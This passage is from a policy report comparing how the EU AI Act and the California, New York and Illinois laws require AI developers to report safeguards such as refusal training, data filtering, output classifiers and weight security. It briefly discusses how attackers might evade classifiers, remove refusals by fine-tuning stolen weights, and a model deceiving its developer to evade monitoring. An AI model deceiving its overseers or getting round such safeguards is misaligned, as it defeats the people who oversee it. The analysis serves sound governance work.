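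Being asked may also have changed what companies were willing to publish. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would secure their model weights. At the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about doing so. The index prompted some companies to disclose new information, apparently without much difficulty.

The reply is convincing for weight security at that level of detail, but not necessarily for other measures. Google also argues that several harmless facts can be revealing in combination, and one safe disclosure doesn't disprove that. IBM earned every upstream point, which shows that much greater openness is possible. However, IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million, so rivals presumably have less to gain from copying it than from copying Gemini.

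The risk that disclosure will help attackers is probably greatest at the deployment layer. Someone trying to get past a live classifier would benefit from knowing its exact threshold or the phrases it misses, and a criminal would benefit from knowing which patterns get an account closed. Developers can change these details quickly, so a leak needn't do lasting damage, but that is little reason to publish them. An overall miss rate is much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic has published the formula that combines the scores from two of its filters, which suggests that a developer can explain a good deal about a classifier without making it useless.

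The danger of publishing details about data filtering depends on who has the weights. An exact list of removed documents would show someone with an open-weight model what to collect to restore the missing knowledge. The filter's detailed rules could help someone write a harmful document that passes it. METR accepted Anthropic's decision to keep such technical details out of a public report. But these risks don't justify hiding whether a developer filtered out dangerous biology, roughly how much text it removed, or how the model's test scores changed.

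Concern about competitors is more plausible for training data, because a good method of preparing it is valuable and fairly easy to copy. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits over training data give several developers another reason for secrecy, and suggest that publishing risk evaluations could expose a company to legal claims. Withholding information for these reasons is understandable, but it protects the company without making its safeguards more secure.

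The security objection looks weakest for the results of refusal training. In the index's made-up example for bioweapons, a model gave harmful answers to 62 per cent of test requests before training and 12 per cent afterwards. Publishing those figures doesn't teach anyone how to get a harmful answer. Publishing the prompts is riskier if they include new jailbreaks or real details about weapons. The example avoids this risk by using HarmBench, a test collection that outsiders already have. A developer could publish its code for such a test and keep its most dangerous questions private, but under the current rules it would earn the reproducibility point only if outsiders could repeat all its mitigation tests.

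## What laws and codes require developers to report

Most of the disclosures that Stanford's team scored in 2025 were voluntary. Laws in the European Union and three American states now require some of them. These laws are of limited help in telling whether a safeguard is in the model's weights or in the system around them, because developers don't have to sort their mitigations by layer in what they publish.

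| Law | Position in December 2026 | Next dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies to new models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Older models must comply by August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | First yearly state report on incidents due from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed and amended, not yet in force | In effect on 1 January 2027 |
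| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in force | In effect on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and yearly audits from 2028 |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer that doesn't sign the Code can show compliance in other ways.

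The state laws closely resemble each other. New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the state's law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed both, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

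### Which models the laws cover

The state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models more widely and adds stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 operations. Drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected the stricter duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

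An important open-weight model can fall below both thresholds. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a plausible rate, the total comes to

$$2.1 \times 10^6 \times 3600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

On this rough estimate, OpenAI could release the same model today without having to report on its mitigations to any state, even though it could never recall the weights.

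All four laws attach these duties to a model, but the state laws don't clearly define what counts as part of one. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That definition alone could include a chat model's filters. The rest of the text suggests that "model" means the weights, since it identifies a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. New York's law uses the same definition, and Illinois's defines "foundation model" but not "artificial intelligence model".

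The EU distinguishes more clearly between models and systems. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), is for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Signatories must still consider the software around a model where it affects the risk, so the chapter covers filters as well as model weights.

### Which mitigations the laws name

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million including affiliates, to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how they apply mitigations, review whether the mitigations are adequate before deployment, and use third parties to assess their effectiveness. The only specific kind of mitigation listed is security for unreleased weights. Refusal training, data filtering and output classifiers are covered only by the general term "mitigations".

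The other two states use almost the same list. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York's wording gives officials a better argument against a developer who promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework, but it doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

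Data filtering fits the state laws poorly. A framework must cover mitigations that the developer applies "based on the results of assessments" of what a frontier model can do, but developers filter training data before there is a model to assess. If an assessment of an earlier model prompted the filter, the filter arguably qualifies. Otherwise, its effect could appear only as a low score for dangerous knowledge, as under Google DeepMind's voluntary framework.

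Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version. For a smaller frontier developer, the report covers basic facts such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and "other steps" taken to follow its framework. Descriptions of refusal training or filters would probably go under "other steps". The developer doesn't have to give results with and without each safeguard, and it can include the whole report in its usual model or system card.

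Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers' summaries of their assessments to be machine-readable so that others can verify claims more easily. The duty to publish transparency reports seems to start in January 2027, but the summaries concern assessments under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028. Most of these companies will presumably use the framework that California already requires.

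The EU comes closer to naming the layers. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must keep technical documentation covering how it obtained and curated its training data, including by filtering. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also cover alignment and fine-tuning, so data filtering and refusal training appear separately.

The Code groups data-level, model-level and deployment-level measures together. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the Code, summarises the relevant duty as using mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter's single list of examples includes filtering training data, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and staging access. Security against theft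 has a separate commitment, much as it has a separate category in Google DeepMind's framework.

These are examples, so a signatory may choose among them, but its choices must be robust to attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning and must suit how it releases the model. An output filter could meet these requirements for a served model but not for an open-weight one. The Code therefore takes account of whether a safeguard stays with the weights, although it doesn't sort the list that way.

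### Who sees the reports

The EU gives its regulator much more than it gives the public.

| Law | Public | Officials only |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Summary of training content; summarised framework and model report where necessary | Full framework, full model report and incident reports to the AI Office; technical documentation on request |
| SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to the Office of Emergency Services |
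| RAISE Act | Framework and transparency report | The same kinds of report, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 | Framework, transparency report and redacted audit report | The same kinds of report, to the state emergency agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, supplies the template. The template covers the main sources of data, such as public datasets, licensed material and scraped websites. It also covers how the provider respects copyright holders' objections and removes illegal content when processing the data.

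Most texts on dangerous biology are legal, so a provider could complete the template without mentioning a filter like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. A reader could then mistake the passage on illegal content for an account of all the filtering. The fuller description of data curation goes in the technical documentation, which isn't public.

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. The framework needs only a "high-level description" of mitigation measures (quoted in METR, 2025). The model report is more useful because signatories must describe every safety mitigation they use and the limitations of each. From a good report, an official could tell whether a product depends on refusals or filters.

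The public may not be able to see the full details of a model's mitigations. A signatory publishes a summarised version of its model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That version includes a high-level description of the mitigations, and the signatory can remove details if publishing them would weaken the mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information.

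American state officials don't automatically receive a fuller account of a released model than the public does. The private reports they receive mainly cover incidents and risks from models that developers use internally. New York has created an office called DIGIT to administer its law, and a new research centre will help it review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT may also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could require mitigation results later without a new law.

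Few mitigation failures count as reportable incidents. Under all three state laws, theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, even though the stolen copy would have none of the deployment filters. Anthropic's eleven months of contractor chats without bioweapon filters would probably not have counted either, unless serious harm had followed. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

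### The Illinois audit

Of the three state laws, only SB 315 requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer published, but the developer can require the auditor to work at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

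The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. If a developer promises refusal training in its framework, the auditor can look for evidence that the training took place but doesn't have to find out how well it works. The law grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it is unclear whether this could include a model with its filters off.

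Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. In its summary, the developer gives the required audit report to the state agency and the attorney general. The Act specifies that they are entitled to a redacted copy. It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one. Unless officials do, the auditor will know more about the developer's compliance than the state does.

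### What a developer may withhold

All three state laws let a developer redact information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Illinois also requires it to keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

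These grounds would hardly justify redacting an overall failure rate for refusal training, but a developer may not need them. The developer only has to publish a summary, and if the summary never included the failure rate, there is no redaction to explain.

The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer's claim that its model refuses to help with biological weapons might be misleading if the model complies and a filter blocks the answer, especially if the developer then releases the weights. A developer has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith, and it could support that defence by pointing out that the industry uses "model" vaguely.

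### Replacing refusal training with an output filter

Suppose a developer sells a chat model that it has trained to refuse requests about growing pathogens. It then replaces the model with a new version, post-trained without the refusals from a copy saved before that training, and filters the outputs instead. The pretrained model is the same, and the product gives harmful answers as rarely as before. But a stolen copy of the new version, without the filter, would be much more dangerous in the hands of someone who can't retrain it.

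In California, the developer would have to publish a new transparency report if this made the product a "substantially modified version" of the model. SB 53 doesn't specify a test for that, but leaves the developer to explain in its framework how it decides. The change probably wouldn't qualify if the developer's test is whether the model has gained new capabilities, since refusal training mostly leaves knowledge in place, but it would qualify if the test is whether safeguards in the weights have changed.

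The framework may also need updating. After a material modification, the developer must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so one that had promised refusal training would have to revise that promise to make the switch. A company that had promised only "safeguards appropriate to the risk" could make the switch without revising its framework. The more specific developer therefore has more to report, which unfortunately gives developers an incentive to be vague.

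New York has the same two triggers, but it requires detail, which makes a vague framework harder to defend. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. From 2028, the auditor in Illinois would have to describe any material departure from the framework, so an unreported switch might become public months later, subject to redaction.

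Under the EU's Code, the developer has to update its model report if the change materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. It would have to do so before releasing the new version if that case relied on refusals, but could argue that nothing important had changed if the case relied only on how often the product gives harmful answers. Even then, the AI Office should eventually learn of the switch if the model is among the developer's most capable, because signatories update the reports for those models at least every six months and describe all safety mitigations in them.

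| Law | Must the developer report the switch? | Who would learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unsettled; depends on the developer's framework and its test for a substantial modification | The public, if the developer has to report |
| RAISE Act | Unsettled in the same way, though the framework must be more detailed | The public, if the developer has to report |
| SB 315 | Unsettled; from 2028, an auditor must report it if it materially departs from the framework | The auditor, then the public and the state, with redactions |
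| EU Code | Yes if it undermines the safety case; otherwise in the next regular update for a top model | The AI Office, and perhaps the public in summary |

Even a new transparency report might not mention the switch, because the state laws require summaries of risk assessment results, not comparisons of safeguards. A change to filters alone is even less likely to require a new report. Anthropic published an account of the change when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, but it is not clear that California law required it to do so.

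### When another company runs or changes the model

The original developer can vouch for fewer safeguards once another company has the weights.

| Safeguard | Other company uses the developer's API | Other company runs unchanged weights | Other company fine-tunes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Yes | Yes | Only for the original version |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Only for the original version |
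| Developer's system prompt | Only if the developer still applies it | No | No |
| Developer's output classifier | If it is on for that customer | No | No |

Both "yes" answers for data filtering hold only if the other company doesn't supply the missing knowledge itself, for example through a search tool.

State reporting duties mostly fall on the original developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use, deploy, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law. A hospital that puts another company's chat model in its patient app therefore has no duty under this law to describe the filters it adds or leaves out, though other laws may apply.

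Fine-tuning another company's model rarely makes a firm a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and a firm that downloads a frontier model and trains its refusals away uses a tiny fraction of that. Both states also count the original training run, but they seem to mean only computing by the same developer. Illinois words its definition slightly differently and doesn't make clear whose computing counts, but a small fine-tuning job probably wouldn't bring a company under the law.

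The EU has an explicit rule for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then apply to the modification. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a few dozen examples, so the change that matters most for safety can fall far below the threshold, even though the threshold is meant to identify important changes.

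The European Union's AI Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. The documentation must cover how the provider curated its training data, but the Act has no separate item for refusal training or filters. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty. A company that builds a product on a model may also have duties under the Act's rules for AI systems, depending on the use. The three state laws have no equivalent requirement to inform customers, who have to rely on the public documents and their contracts.

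New York's RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that another person or company was responsible for an incident, but this defence does not pass the reporting duty to anyone else. The developer must report critical incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. It is also unclear from the text whether a copy that a stranger has downloaded and retrained still counts as one of "its" models. If it doesn't, there might be nobody whom the Act requires to report a catastrophe involving that copy.
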